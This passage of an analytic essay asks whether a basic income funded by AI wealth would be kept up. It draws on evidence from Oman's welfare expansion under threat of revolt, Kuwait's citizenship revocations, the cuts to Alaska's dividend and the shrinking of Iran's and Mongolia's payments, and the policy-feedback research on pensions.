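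An armed revolt had begun in 1965 in Dhofar, in southern Oman. In 1968 its leaders adopted Marxism and announced that they meant to liberate the whole country and the neighbouring sheikhdoms. Most of their followers were motivated more by hunger, oppression and the promise of progress than by Marxism. In 1969 a second movement began organising discontented young people in the rest of Oman, and by the middle of 1970 British diplomats feared that the government would fall. That July the sultan's son Qaboos overthrew him with British backing.

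Within days of taking power, Qaboos ordered schools, health facilities and water supplies. Oman had 750 pupils in June 1970 and 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Government spending more than doubled by 1971 but was still only 92 per cent of revenue. Oil revenue allowed Qaboos to increase military spending at the same time, and in 1975 defence and security took 45 per cent of a much larger budget.

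It is hard to say how much of this was fear and how much was kindness. Qaboos had complained in private for years that his father was cut off from the people. But British diplomats' confidential reports record him saying that the sultanate's stability depended on rapid development, and Eibl and Hertog point out that the diplomats had no reason to flatter him in them. They accept that British advisers and a family quarrel make Oman unusual, but other Arabian monarchies also expanded welfare quickly when they faced similar movements, and some did so without a colonial power or a palace coup.

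The years before the coup are evidence against the hope that abundance alone will make rulers generous. Said had oil money and could have afforded more clinics, but he held back because he thought development would make his subjects harder to rule. He kept to this policy until others removed him from power.

### The global test

Eibl and Hertog's explanation is that oil rulers provide welfare when a mass movement threatens to take over the central government. They call such a threat "center-seeking subversion". Without oil, a frightened ruler may be unable to pay for both an army and a welfare state. A separatist movement has a different effect, because better schools across the country do little for people who want to leave it. Their predictions therefore depend on the state's income and the movement's aim:

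| | Movement aims to take over the central government | Movement aims to break away |
|---|---|---|
| Oil-rich state | Welfare improves over the long term | Unclear |
| Oil-poor state | Unclear | Welfare gets worse, if anything |

To test this, they used data from 1950 onwards and counted a country as oil-rich if it consistently received at least $500 of oil income per person. A country entered the threatened group once its anti-system movements scored at least 3 out of 4 in an established democracy database, meaning they posed a substantial threat to the regime.

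The main method, generalised synthetic control, estimates how a threatened country would have developed without the threat, using a weighted combination of unthreatened countries that had previously developed in the same way. For example, if secondary school attendance among teenagers starts at 20 per cent in both the threatened country and the combination, and fifteen years later is 55 per cent in the country and 40 per cent in the combination, the estimated effect is 15 percentage points. The second method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in threatened countries with the change elsewhere and tests whether the gap widens as oil income rises.

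In oil-rich states, a threat to the central government raised secondary enrolment by an estimated fifteen points over the next fifteen years. Access to health care and education also became more equal. The results for primary schools were mixed, partly because even poor countries had often filled theirs already. The improvements usually appeared a few years after the threat and then grew. No other combination of income and movement produced consistent gains. The second method gave much the same pattern, though the result for equal access to education did not hold in every version.

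The kind of movement seems to matter too. The effect held for left-wing movements, which usually demand redistribution, but not for the smaller group of religious and fascist ones. It also disappeared when Eibl and Hertog replaced oil income with income from other minerals or foreign aid, though those sums were much smaller. Physical repression increased after threats of every type, so rulers who built clinics did so in addition to repressing people.

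Eibl and Hertog attribute lasting welfare to pressure from permanent organisations that recruit, learn and choose their targets, rather than to passing riots. That is a demanding standard for people living on a basic income, since those without a shared workplace would have to build such organisations from scratch.

The study lacks evidence on the points that matter most to the argument about basic income. It measures schooling and health, not cash payments, and a ruler might also value these for producing soldiers and clerks. Threats are also not random, since bad government may provoke them, although Eibl and Hertog argue that this should make improvement harder to detect. Their results show that threats can make oil rulers more generous, but they did not test whether unthreatened oil rulers provide less than governments without oil.

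### What happened after the threat passed

Oman's government had defeated the Dhofar rebels by 1976, and left-wing movements had virtually vanished by the end of the decade. Half a century later, the government still provides generous public services, whereas rulers in the models of promises made under threat stop paying once the danger is over.

Eibl and Hertog offer two reasons why welfare tends to last. People and institutions come to depend on existing programmes, and cutting a programme gives opponents something to rally around. If a government closes every hospital on the same morning, each angry citizen knows that the others are angry too, which makes a revolt much easier to organise. This fits Ova's result that a sudden loss is more dangerous to rulers than a slow one.

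The second reason still relies on fear. Omanis never lost the ability to revolt, so we cannot tell from their experience whether the services lasted out of habit or because the government remembered 1970. The difference would matter under labour-replacing AI, because payments sustained by habit might survive the arrival of robot police, while payments that depended on fear would not. One long-lived case is also weak evidence that withdrawal is rare. If every such scheme had a 2 per cent chance of ending each year, about a third would still last as long as Oman's.

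### Norway and the dispute over democracy

Norway is the usual example of an oil state that treats its citizens well without being pushed to by a revolt. It saves its oil income in a sovereign wealth fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, according to Drago and Laine in *The Intelligence Curse*. They quote Steinar Holden, an economist who has advised Norway's finance ministry, on why other countries may find this hard to copy. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a press that watched the government.

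Norway is a poor test of what happens to people whom the state does not need, because it is a democracy that still depends on taxpayers. By Drago and Laine's own figures, oil provides about 30 per cent of its government's revenue, compared with 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. The other 70 per cent of Norway's revenue has to come from an economy in which Norwegians work.

Drago and Laine also cite *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019), which compared twelve developing countries with artificial twins built in much the same way as Eibl and Hertog's. In most of the twelve, democracy ended up weaker than in the twin, by 8 per cent on average. India and Colombia, the only two that had been strongly democratic beforehand, showed no significant effect.

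Two countries are a small basis for a rule, and neither relied much on its oil. Natural resources brought in about 2 per cent of GDP in India and 7 per cent in Colombia in the years before the event that Masi and Ricciuti studied. That event was the peak in oil discoveries, after which new finds become rarer, rather than the first discovery. AI has no obvious equivalent of this peak, when Masi and Ricciuti expected rulers to tighten control to hold on to what was left.

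Scholars also dispute whether oil harms democracy at all. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that earlier studies covered too few years and missed lasting differences, unrelated to oil, between countries. With data going back to 1800, they found no sign of a resource curse.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of countries producing at least $100 of oil per person, and at five times the rate of those producing $500. Haber and Menaldo had found it reassuring that most resource-rich states became more democratic over time, but countries without oil had moved much further toward democracy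 in the same period.

Until the late 1960s, seven large Western companies took most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. In the 1970s the governments of those countries nationalised the industry or forced better terms, and oil began to hold back democracy soon afterwards. Andersen and Ross think this happened because the money now went to governments. A government that taxed AI companies heavily to fund a basic income would similarly have a large revenue that did not depend on its citizens. However, the finding is about dictatorships that fail to become democracies, so it is much weaker evidence about whether an established democracy would stop holding elections.

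### Cuts to benefits in the Gulf

The energy researcher Jim Krane argues that Gulf rulers can take benefits back, in a paper summarised in Rice University's *Mideast energy subsidy reforms succeed against the odds*. By 2019 at least nine governments in the Middle East and North Africa had raised the price of fuel, electricity or desalinated water, in some cases for the first time in more than fifty years. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain had also introduced a 5 per cent tax on goods and services. Many scholars used to think that Gulf rulers could not withdraw benefits, and described cheap fuel and power as rights of citizenship that people received in exchange for leaving politics to the ruling family.

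Citizens mostly accepted this and did not demand democracy in return, but a similar reform in Ecuador caused chaos. Krane concludes that the benefits are better called "customary privileges", which a government can restrict to people on low incomes or exchange for something else. He adds that governments seem able to do this as long as the total value of the benefits stays roughly the same, and that the new arrangement comes with more repression.

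Cheap energy had led people to burn so much oil and gas at home that less was left to export, which threatened the income that paid for everything else. The rulers acted to protect their budgets, not because they had stopped caring what their citizens thought. A government with fast-growing revenue from AI would feel less of this budget pressure.

Some benefits are probably harder to cut than others. Gengler, Shockley and Ewers (2019), in *Refinancing the Rentier State*, asked Qataris to choose between competing subsidies and kinds of state spending. Benefits open to every citizen mattered more for people's side of the bargain with the state than private favours, which go disproportionately to the elite. This is mildly encouraging for a basic income, which is universal by definition. But the survey measured what people want to keep, and Qataris have few ways to punish a ruler who ignores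 them.

### Kuwait's withdrawals of citizenship

A universal payment can also shrink because fewer people count as members of society. In March 2024, Kuwait began revoking citizenship on a scale unprecedented in the Arab world. According to The National's *Kuwait’s mass citizenship revocations explained* (2025), Kuwaiti citizenship gives access to health care, education, government jobs, subsidised housing and utilities, interest-free marriage loans and monthly food rations.

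An independent tracker quoted in New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate* had counted 71,059 revocations of Kuwaiti citizenship by 15 April 2026, or 4.6 per cent of all citizens. Later revocations include over 2,000 in a single round in June (The National, *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2,000 people in latest crackdown*, 2026), at least 415 in October (Al-Monitor, *Kuwait strips 415 more of citizenship as crackdown continues*, 2026) and another round on 6 December (Arab Times, *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals*, 2026). Those alone would take the tracker's total past 73,000.

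Nobody outside the government knows how many people have lost Kuwaiti citizenship. The government stopped publishing regular figures in September 2025, according to Middle East Eye's *Kuwait citizenship crackdown leaves widows stateless and critics in exile*. When the government names a person as stripped of citizenship, wives, children and grandchildren who received theirs through that person can lose it too. A Kuwaiti academic told New Lines Magazine that the total might reach 250,000 to 300,000.

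New Lines Magazine found that most of the people stripped of Kuwaiti citizenship had acquired it legally, although officials say they are removing people who forged documents or secretly held a second nationality. The largest group is foreign-born women who married Kuwaiti men and gave up their previous nationality. Nearly 29,000 of them had lost their citizenship by August 2025, some decades after receiving it.

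People who lose their citizenship do not always lose the benefits. Kuwait's social affairs ministry promised that these women would keep them if they "regularised their status" with the authorities, according to The National's *Foreign-born women stripped of Kuwaiti citizenship to retain benefits, ministry says* (2025). But the interior minister said in a television interview that he would restore privileges only to women with a clean security file, so what had been an entitlement now depended on official approval. One mother who relied on a state allowance told New Lines Magazine that she might no longer be able to pay her rent. Middle East Eye reports that a divorced woman who said publicly that she would get her citizenship back through the law lost her phone line and her state health care, and that the authorities then deported her to Egypt without her children.

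Kuwaitis who lose their citizenship can appeal to a committee that the cabinet appoints, but not to a court. Members of parliament elected in 2016 proposed giving judges power over revocation, and a pressure group helped defeat the proposal. In May 2024 the emir dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution. Revocations rose steeply that autumn.

Kuwait's campaign to revoke citizenship has political as well as financial explanations. Andrew McIntosh of the rights group Salam told Middle East Eye that it was partly a way to maintain welfare without sinking the economy. Others see an attack on Kuwait's limited democracy. Bedouins, who make up most naturalised citizens, had become the main part of the parliamentary opposition, and a change in the law now reserves the vote for people whom the state classes as Kuwaiti by origin. Revoking citizenship allows a government to remove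 people from both the payroll and the electorate.

A government could also remove people from a basic income, and if the budget were fixed, the remaining recipients would have a financial reason not to object. When a fixed amount is divided equally, removing one person in twenty gives everyone else about 5 per cent more, and removing one in five gives them 25 per cent more. Kuwait's benefits do not work exactly like this, and fear of the authorities is a better explanation for the public's silence there.

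Kuwait also complicates the claim that economic usefulness keeps people safe. Gulf media reported that Mahmoud Haidar, a billionaire and prominent investor, was among the people who lost their citizenship in October 2026. Foreigners make up about two-thirds of the population, and Kuwait relies heavily on their labour, yet they have much less protection than citizens. Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Kuwait 2025* describes thousands of summary arrests and deportations of migrants. A worker who is easy to replace has little leverage, even in an economy that could not run without workers. These workers fit badly with Premise 1 of the argument, that the powerful provide for people who repay them.

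### How far AI resembles oil

Drago and Laine compare AI with oil because both need a lot of capital, leave control with a few companies and states, and bring in money without the help of most citizens. They expect AI to be worse than oil for ordinary people.

A ruler who expects oil to run out has some reason to educate people and build other industries, as Saudi Arabia is trying to do with its Vision 2030 plan. AI would not run out, so that reason would disappear. This difference could also benefit recipients, which Drago and Laine do not discuss. The Gulf governments cut subsidies because their oil income was under strain, and a government whose AI income kept growing could avoid cutting payments.

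Oil states still need some of their citizens to work. Few work on the wells, but the state employs many more as soldiers, police, teachers and clerks. Eibl and Hertog list defections from the security forces among the main risks of repression. If AI and robots replaced state employees, including the security forces, rulers would have one less reason to prefer welfare to force.

Oil states sell most of what they produce to foreigners, so they keep their income even if their own citizens are too poor to buy anything. Drago and Laine expect AI companies to be in a similar position, trading with one another and with governments. But foreigners can also put pressure on a ruler. British officials wanted Sultan Said to build hospitals and helped to remove him when he would not. Foreign support can also let a ruler ignore the public, as Eibl and Hertog acknowledge. Outsiders would have less influence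 of either kind over a state that made everything it needed with its own machines.

Drago and Laine considered whether people could force an AI-rich dictatorship to provide for them, as the rebels in Oman did. They gave three objections:

1. A threat does not remove the ruler's incentive to neglect people. It only adds a reason to act against that incentive for a while.
2. A regime that buys people off can return to repression later.
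3. With AI surveillance and autonomous drones, a state could spot nearly every serious threat and defeat an armed uprising.

The first objection correctly identifies the incentive, but recipients may not care why a ruler pays them if the money keeps coming. Oman's fifty years of welfare is evidence against the second objection, though the subsidy cuts and Kuwait's revocations show that Gulf rulers can take back a lot without abolishing anything.

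The third is much harder to answer, and Eibl and Hertog's results support it. The oil states that built welfare under threat did not become more capable in general. Gulf monarchies were good at handing out benefits but poor at regulating their societies or gathering information about them, so a movement could grow before the ruler understood how large it was. A ruler with AI surveillance could find a movement's organisers while there were still only a few dozen of them, and would never need to build the schools that might have kept others from joining. Drago and Laine conclude that dictatorships with labour-replacing AI would neglect their people, and that democracy is probably necessary to prevent this neglect.

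## What happened to cash dividends in Alaska, Iran and Mongolia

Alaska is a partial test of whether democracy is enough to protect a payment, because it holds free elections and its government relies mainly on resource wealth. Budget director Lacey Sanders's *Overview of the FY2027 Governor's Budget* (2026) forecasts that oil revenue and earnings on invested oil money will supply nearly nine-tenths of what the state can spend freely. Alaska has no personal income tax. Since 1982 it has paid almost every resident an equal cash dividend each year.

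Iran and Mongolia began paying cash to nearly all their citizens around 2010. The payments in Alaska, Iran and Mongolia were never enough to live on comfortably, but they are the closest real cases to a UBI funded by resource wealth. All three governments later took back much of what they had promised.

### How Alaska's dividend works

Alaskans voted in 1976 to amend their constitution and create the Alaska Permanent Fund. At least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and some related income must go into the fund's principal, which the state can invest but not spend. The earnings go into a separate earnings reserve, which the legislature can spend by a simple majority. The fund held $91.9 billion on 30 June 2026, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026). About $73.8 billion of this was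 principal and the rest was in the reserve. Divided equally, the fund would come to about $124,000 for each of Alaska's roughly 740,000 residents.

State law sets out a formula for the dividend, which Justice Winfree (2017) described in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*:

1. Add up the fund's net income over the last five years and take 21 per cent of the total.
2. Set aside half of that amount for dividends.
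3. Divide it by the number of eligible residents.

If Alaska's fund earned $5 billion a year for five years, the total would be $25 billion. The formula takes 21 percent of that, or $5.25 billion, and pays out half, or $2.625 billion. Split among 625,000 recipients, that would be $4,200 each. Because the formula covers five years, one bad year in the markets lowers the dividend only a little.

The legislature's first plan, in 1980, would have paid people more the longer they had lived in Alaska. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that this violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and the state then paid everyone the same $1,000. Newcomers got their full share because a court outside the state could overrule the politicians who paid the dividend.

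### The 2016 veto and the court's ruling

After oil prices collapsed in 2014, Alaska ran annual deficits of nearly $3 billion for several years. Its savings outside the Permanent Fund fell from almost $16 billion to under $2 billion by 2020, according to *The Fiscal Year 2027 Budget*, an analysis by the legislature's non-partisan Legislative Finance Division.

In May 2016 Alaska's legislature approved an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends, as the formula required. Governor Bill Walker vetoed part of this, leaving $695.65 million. An override required three-quarters of the legislature, which met in July but did not hold a vote. Each eligible Alaskan received $1,022, about half of what they had expected. Walker told the Associated Press (2017) that the veto was his hardest decision as governor, but that without it there might be no future dividends.

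State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. Alaska's constitution forbids the state to dedicate revenue to a special purpose in advance, because its framers wanted each legislature to decide its own spending. The 1976 amendment made an exception for the Permanent Fund and required the fund's income to go into the state's general fund "unless otherwise provided by law". Wielechowski argued that these words allowed the legislature to pass a law that sent money to dividends automatically every year, so that a governor could not veto the money.

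The state supreme court unanimously disagreed, holding that the exception covered money going into the fund and not the income coming out of it. The judges found almost no sign that legislators in 1976 had discussed dedicating the income, and nothing in the ballot or the press that would have led voters to expect it. Without another constitutional amendment, Winfree wrote, the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

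The formula is still law, but it does not oblige the legislature to provide the money. In 2006 the court had similarly let a governor veto bonus payments that a statute required for older Alaskans. Alaskans had received a dividend for more than thirty years and many regarded it as theirs by right, but legally it depended on a new decision by politicians every year.

### What Alaskans have received since

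Alaska has not followed its dividend formula since 2015. In 2017 it paid $1,100, when the formula would have given more than $2,300 (Alaska Public Media, *PFD announcement fanfare is gone as dividends are cut in half*, 2017). The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the lowest since 1982 after adjusting for inflation (Sabbatini, *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1*, 2026). The formula would have given about $3,800 that year (Fortune, 2025).

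The Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) lists Alaska's 2026 payment as $1,200, made up of a $1,000 dividend and $200 of energy relief. The war between the United States and Iran raised oil prices, and the extra oil revenue funded the relief. Brad Keithley, who campaigns against the cuts, estimates in *PFD cuts leave money on the table* (2026) that the formula would have given roughly $3,900.

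| Year | Paid per person | Under the formula | Dividend as a share of the formula amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1,022 | About $2,000 | About half |
| 2017 | $1,100 | Over $2,300 | Under half |
| 2025 | $1,000 | About $3,800 | About a quarter |
| 2026 | $1,000, plus $200 relief | About $3,900 | About a quarter |

Official figures support Keithley's estimate. In January 2026 the Legislative Finance Division expected a formula dividend of about $3,700, and Sanders about $3,650. The fund's realised income for the year to June was $8.2 billion, compared with a January forecast of about $5.6 billion. Higher income raises the formula amount.

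The dividend has not fallen steadily. In 2022, an election year with high oil prices, Alaskans received $3,284, including energy relief. But the dividend has shrunk while the fund has grown. The fund was worth $66.3 billion in June 2019, according to Alaska Public Media's *Alaska Permanent Fund grew by $1.4B in last fiscal year* (2019), so it has since grown by almost 40 per cent before inflation. The state drew $2.7 billion from the fund for 2018's dividend and for public services, and 37 per cent of that went to dividends. In the current budget, about 17 per cent of a $4 billion draw goes to dividends.

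A growing fund does not guarantee a growing dividend, because the dividend depends on how much of the fund's income the state needs for other purposes. Falling oil revenue had greatly increased that need.

### Why voters let the dividend shrink

The obvious reason Alaska pays less than the full dividend is that the money also funds other things voters want. The full formula dividend for 2026 would have cost about $2.37 billion, nearly as much as schools and health combined. The governor's budget gave them $1.41 billion and $1.05 billion from the same unrestricted state money. Paying the full dividend would also have left a deficit of $1.5 billion, to be covered from a reserve of about $3 billion.

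Mike Dunleavy was elected governor of Alaska in 2018 after promising to restore full dividends. In 2019 he vetoed more than $400 million of other spending, including much of the state university's funding, and opponents began a campaign to remove him from office. Although many Alaskans wanted a larger dividend, there was also widespread opposition to the cuts that would have helped pay for it.

Since then, the governor has routinely proposed a full dividend and a large deficit, and the legislature has reduced the dividend and spent more on other things. The Legislative Finance Division calls the dividend a "shock absorber" because it rises and falls with oil prices while most other spending stays fairly stable. For 2026 the governor asked for $2,365.9 million for dividends. The House approved $992.4 million, enough for $1,500 each, and the Senate reduced this to $674.1 million, according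 to the division's *Transaction Change Detail* (2026). The House budget, which passed by 21 votes to 19, also included nearly $158 million in extra money for schools (Smith, 2026, *Alaska House passes draft operating budget with a $1,500 PFD*).

A tax could pay for both services and dividends. In *Once you see the math on this, you can't unsee it* (2026), Keithley calculates that a flat 5.2 per cent income tax, which would include non-residents who earn money in Alaska, would close the state's average gap of $2.45 billion a year. Cutting dividends to close the gap would cost each recipient about $3,800. A single person would need an income of about $73,000 to pay that much under the flat tax, and a family of four would need about $292,000 to pay four times that.

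Keithley estimates that the dividend cuts cost four out of five Alaskan families more than the alternatives would. The cuts take about two and a half times as large a share of income from middle-income households as from the richest fifth. Defenders of the cuts reply that federal income tax takes about 14 per cent of every dividend, so a dollar kept by the state does more for Alaska than a dollar paid out. Keithley answers that visitors and non-resident workers would pay part of a new tax, which would more than offset the money lost to federal tax.

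If most families would be better off with the tax, self-interest alone does not explain why they put up with the dividend cuts. Keithley suspects that legislators favour the cuts because they cost richer households less. That fits his figures but does not prove motive. A new tax is also more visible than a smaller dividend because it takes money that people already have. Voters may also doubt that politicians would use the tax to restore dividends.

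The rules also make the dividend easier to cut than to pay in full. Supporters of a full dividend need a majority in both chambers and the governor's agreement every year, while the governor alone can reduce the amount unless three-quarters of the legislature votes to override. Raising other revenue is just as difficult. In 2025 the legislature passed a tax change aimed at digital businesses that would have raised $25 million to $65 million a year. Governor Dunleavy vetoed it, although he was asking for dividends that would cost many times more.

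Most of the money Alaska cut from its dividend went to services used by the same people who lost part of their payment, so the powerful did not simply keep it. But the cuts were hardest on the people who relied most on the cash, and their votes did not prevent them. A UBI in a country without paid work would also have to compete with hospitals and schools for public money, and its recipients could be outvoted by people who owned enough capital not to need it.

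### Why Alaska still pays it

Alaska has nevertheless paid a dividend every year since 1982. Supporters hoped from the start that it would give residents a reason to protect the fund, and politicians still seem to fear the reaction to ending it. Since 2020, lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The pattern held in 2026 only because of the extra $200.

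Paying a smaller dividend is also a workable compromise. Legislators can cut the dividend to fund schools, and they can cut it again the next year without passing a law to abolish it. Abolishing the dividend would unite everyone who opposes ending it, while a vote to pay $1,000 instead of $1,500 starts an argument about the budget.

Alaska's run of 45 payments is some evidence that the dividend is safe from abolition, but not that it is safe from cuts, since every dividend since 2016 has been below the formula amount. Even the evidence about abolition is limited, for the same reason as Oman's. If the chance of abolition were a constant 6 per cent a year, a run of 45 payments would still happen about one time in sixteen.

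### How inflation reduced Iran's payment

Iran's payment made up a much larger share of people's income. In December 2010 the government of Mahmoud Ahmadinejad sharply raised the controlled prices of petrol, electricity and bread. To compensate people, it paid 455,000 rials a month for almost every Iranian. This was worth about $45 at the time and came to more than a quarter of the median household's income. The higher prices did not raise enough money to cover the payments, so the government borrowed from the central bank.

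Iran's payment stayed the same in rials while prices rose, partly because of international sanctions. In 2014 Hassan Rouhani's government asked better-off people to give up the payment, and the great majority applied to keep it. But the government could leave the amount unchanged without their agreement. By early 2022 prices were roughly ten times as high as in 2010, so the payment had lost about nine-tenths of its purchasing power and was worth about $1.50 at the market exchange rate.

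Later Iranian governments added to the payment or replaced it, usually when they were taking away another benefit or facing unrest. In November 2019 the government raised petrol prices by at least half and promised to return the money to about 60 million people. Protests broke out across the country, and the security forces killed hundreds of people. In May 2022 the government stopped supplying cheap foreign currency for most food imports. It began paying 4 million rials a month for each person in the poorest three-tenths of the population, 3 million for most others, and nothing for the richest tenth.

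In January 2026, during protests over the collapse of the currency, Iran's government offered each person 10 million rials (about $7) in monthly credit, which they could spend only on basic goods. The original cash payment had gone to nearly everyone without restrictions, but later programs paid different amounts to different groups or limited what people could buy.

Iranians received new promises when the government was under pressure, and inflation then reduced their value. Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts something similar when people can threaten a government only occasionally. But sanctions and poor economic management also made Iran poorer, so the loss was not entirely the government's choice. The government could have protected recipients by tying the payment to prices, but that would have cost more while its income was under strain.

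### Why Mongolia stopped paying everyone

Before Mongolia's 2008 election, both main parties promised citizens large sums from the country's new mines. The government set up a Human Development Fund in 2009 and began paying every citizen in 2010. By 2011 each person was receiving 21,000 tugrik a month, about $17.

The politicians had promised the money before mining revenue could cover it. The fund relied partly on advances from mining companies and on borrowing. The payments also added to inflation. In 2012, Mongolia replaced the universal payment with 20,000 tugrik a month for each child. It later limited that benefit to poorer families during a lending programme with the International Monetary Fund, then expanded it again during the pandemic.

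Elections helped create Mongolia's universal payment, because each party gained by offering more than its rival and the money did not have to be found until after the vote. But elections did not keep the payment going. It lasted little more than two years, so households had little time to come to depend on it. Adults who could work lost their payment. Children's benefits proved easier to defend, perhaps because they cost less and voters tend to think of children as deserving.

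### When a payment prevents conflict and when it provokes it

Iran's payments have changed, and their size may affect whether they keep the peace. In Tito Cordella and Harun Onder's model, described in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (2020), transferring a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, but transferring a small share can trigger it. They also found that giving the money to regional governments allows people to consume the most, while paying people directly prevents violence most effectively.

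An example, with numbers that are not from the paper, shows how a small payment could be worse than none. Suppose oil brings in 100 a year. An uprising costs 10 to organise and has a 30 per cent chance of capturing all of next year's oil income. If it fails, people lose next year's payment. Without a payment to lose, the expected gain from an uprising is 0.3 × 100 − 10, or 20.

In this example, payments between 10 and 20 are dangerous because people can afford an uprising and could expect to gain more from it (20) than the payment they would lose. People who receive less than 10 cannot afford to revolt, and those who receive more than 20 would lose more than they could expect to gain.

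Cordella and Onder also distinguish between the payments that are best to promise in advance and those the payer will still want to make when they come due. Only some of the payments that are best to promise are self-enforcing, meaning that the payer keeps making them out of self-interest. These are a direct exception to premise 4 of the argument against relying on a basic income, that nothing else makes a future payer go on paying. The exception is uncomfortable, though, because some self-enforcing payments prevent conflict by strengthening a repressive regime.

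The exception also depends on people being able to mount a successful uprising. If the chance of success in the example falls from 30 to 5 per cent, an uprising is worth 0.05 × 100 − 10, or −5. Nobody would then revolt, whatever the payment, so the ruler could safely pay nothing. Robot police and AI surveillance could reduce the chance of success in this way.

Gradually cutting a payment might be riskier for a ruler in this model than in Ova's, where people get used to a slow loss. In this model, a payment that shrinks from 25 to 15 enters the dangerous range however slowly it falls. Iran's 2019 protests give some support to Ova's model, since they began with an overnight rise in petrol prices and not with the nine-year decline of the cash payment. But Iran is only one case, and people who had become poorer over those years may have been readier to protest when petrol prices rose.

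### Comparing the three payments

Of the four forms of withdrawal, erosion did the most damage in Alaska and Iran, while Mongolia abolished its universal payment outright:

| | Abolition | Erosion | New conditions | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | No | Yes, by paying less than the formula amount | No | The US Supreme Court stopped unequal shares for newcomers |
| Iran | Replaced in 2022 | Yes, through inflation | Credit limited to basic goods | Richest tenth left out in 2022 |
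| Mongolia | Yes, in 2012 | Little time for it | No | Adults lost the payment and children kept one |

Alaska's dividend lasted and Mongolia's did not, although both places held competitive elections, so democracy alone does not explain which payments lasted. Alaska built up a fund for six years before it paid its first dividend, and it paid from investment earnings. Mongolia spent mining income it had not yet received. Alaska's savings seem to have kept its dividend going, but they did not prevent cuts to its size.

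In all three places, most adults could still look for work, and their governments and employers still needed many of them to work. An Alaskan who lost $2,900 of dividend could try to earn it back, which made the cut easier to bear and probably easier for politicians to make. People with no other income would have far more reason to fight a cut of the same proportion, but they could not strike and might have little money to organise. We cannot tell from the history of these payments whether their stronger motive would outweigh their weaker means of resisting.

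## Pensioners and other voters whose work is not needed

Every rich country already supports millions of people who could not easily replace that income by working, and most of them are old. US Social Security, which pays retired and disabled workers and their families, supported 70 million people in December 2025 and cost $1,609 billion that year, according to the *2026 OASDI Trustees Report*. That is about $23,000 per recipient, or 23 times Alaska's 2025 dividend.

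Trammell and Ho use payments like these to argue that fears about basic income may be too fatalistic. They point out that essentially every developed country makes large transfers to the destitute, the disabled and especially the elderly, although few employers want their labour. In their view, nothing inherently prevents a society from doing this indefinitely.

The basic income campaigner Scott Santens rejects critics' fear that a government could silence people by threatening to stop their income. In *Won't basic income give too much power to whomever distributes it?*, he argues that if this were true, retired Americans would meekly support whoever was in power. Instead they vote more than any other age group and criticise presidents freely, and "It's the government that is afraid of seniors." He adds that older people already depended on the government for income and health insurance when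 Congress gave them prescription drug cover. He expects a UBI to become "practically untouchable" in the same way.

Santens also cites Alaska's dividend, which has survived for decades but has shrunk to about a quarter of the amount set by its formula. Pensions are a better test of his claim because people depend on them far more. Pensioners have leverage through their votes but little economic bargaining power, so their history should show how well votes and organisation can protect an income without that power.

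### How a benefit creates its own defenders

*Policy feedback* is the process by which a benefit creates a group of recipients who organise to defend it. The political scientist Paul Pierson used the idea in *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994) to explain why Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher cut social programmes less than they intended.

Recipients notice a pension cut, and each loses much more than each taxpayer gains. If Congress cut the benefits of Social Security's 70 million recipients by $1,000 each per year, it would save $70 billion a year, or about $380 for each of the 185 million people who pay the system's payroll taxes. People also tend to react more strongly to a loss than to a gain of the same size, so a politician can expect more anger from recipients than thanks from taxpayers.

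Recipients also build organisations. AARP, an American association for older people founded in 1958, had 28 million members and a staff of 1,300 by the late 1980s. Pierson found that governments made large cuts only when they could divide a programme's supporters, compensate them or hide what they were doing.

Reagan's first attempt to cut Social Security did none of these. In May 1981 his administration proposed about $45 billion in cuts. The largest would have reduced benefits by a quarter for people who retired early, starting the following January, which would have given the 1.4 million people affected little time to change their plans. The Senate voted 96–0 to oppose "precipitous" cuts. When the stock market crashed in 1987, Reagan offered to negotiate over every part of the budget except Social Security.

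Social security transfers barely changed as a share of GDP under either leader. Pierson's *The New Politics of the Welfare State* (1996) gives figures for Britain of 11.7 per cent in 1980 and 12.2 per cent in 1990, and for the United States of 10.9 per cent in 1980 and 10.8 per cent in 1989. These totals can hide cuts, because spending also rises when more people are old or unemployed.

The share of British workers in unions fell from over 55 per cent in 1979 to 35 per cent in 1993, yet social spending held up. Pierson thinks mature programmes no longer needed the labour movement that had helped create them, because their recipients and staff had become a political force of their own. He makes an exception for benefits that only unions defend, such as unemployment insurance. The British case is some of the best evidence that payments can survive a decline in workers' bargaining power, although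 employers still needed workers throughout.

Pierson could not observe what would have happened under other leaders. In *Was Pierson right?*, Podestà (2018) estimated this by combining data from 15 other rich countries into artificial versions of Britain and the United States. He found no significant effect on total transfers per person or on an index of how generous the main benefits were. But British pensions, supposedly the hardest benefits to cut, became significantly less generous than in the artificial Britain.

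### How Social Security made older Americans politically active

In the 1950s, older Americans took less part in politics than younger people. Social Security was then small and covered only some of them. The political scientist Andrea Campbell argues in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that the programme's growth helped to reverse the gap in participation.

According to her short summary of the research, *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans to Be Active Citizens*, a steady income and retirement gave older people the means to take part in politics, and depending on a government programme gave them a reason to. A benefit based on age also turned people with little else in common into a group that parties and associations could recruit.

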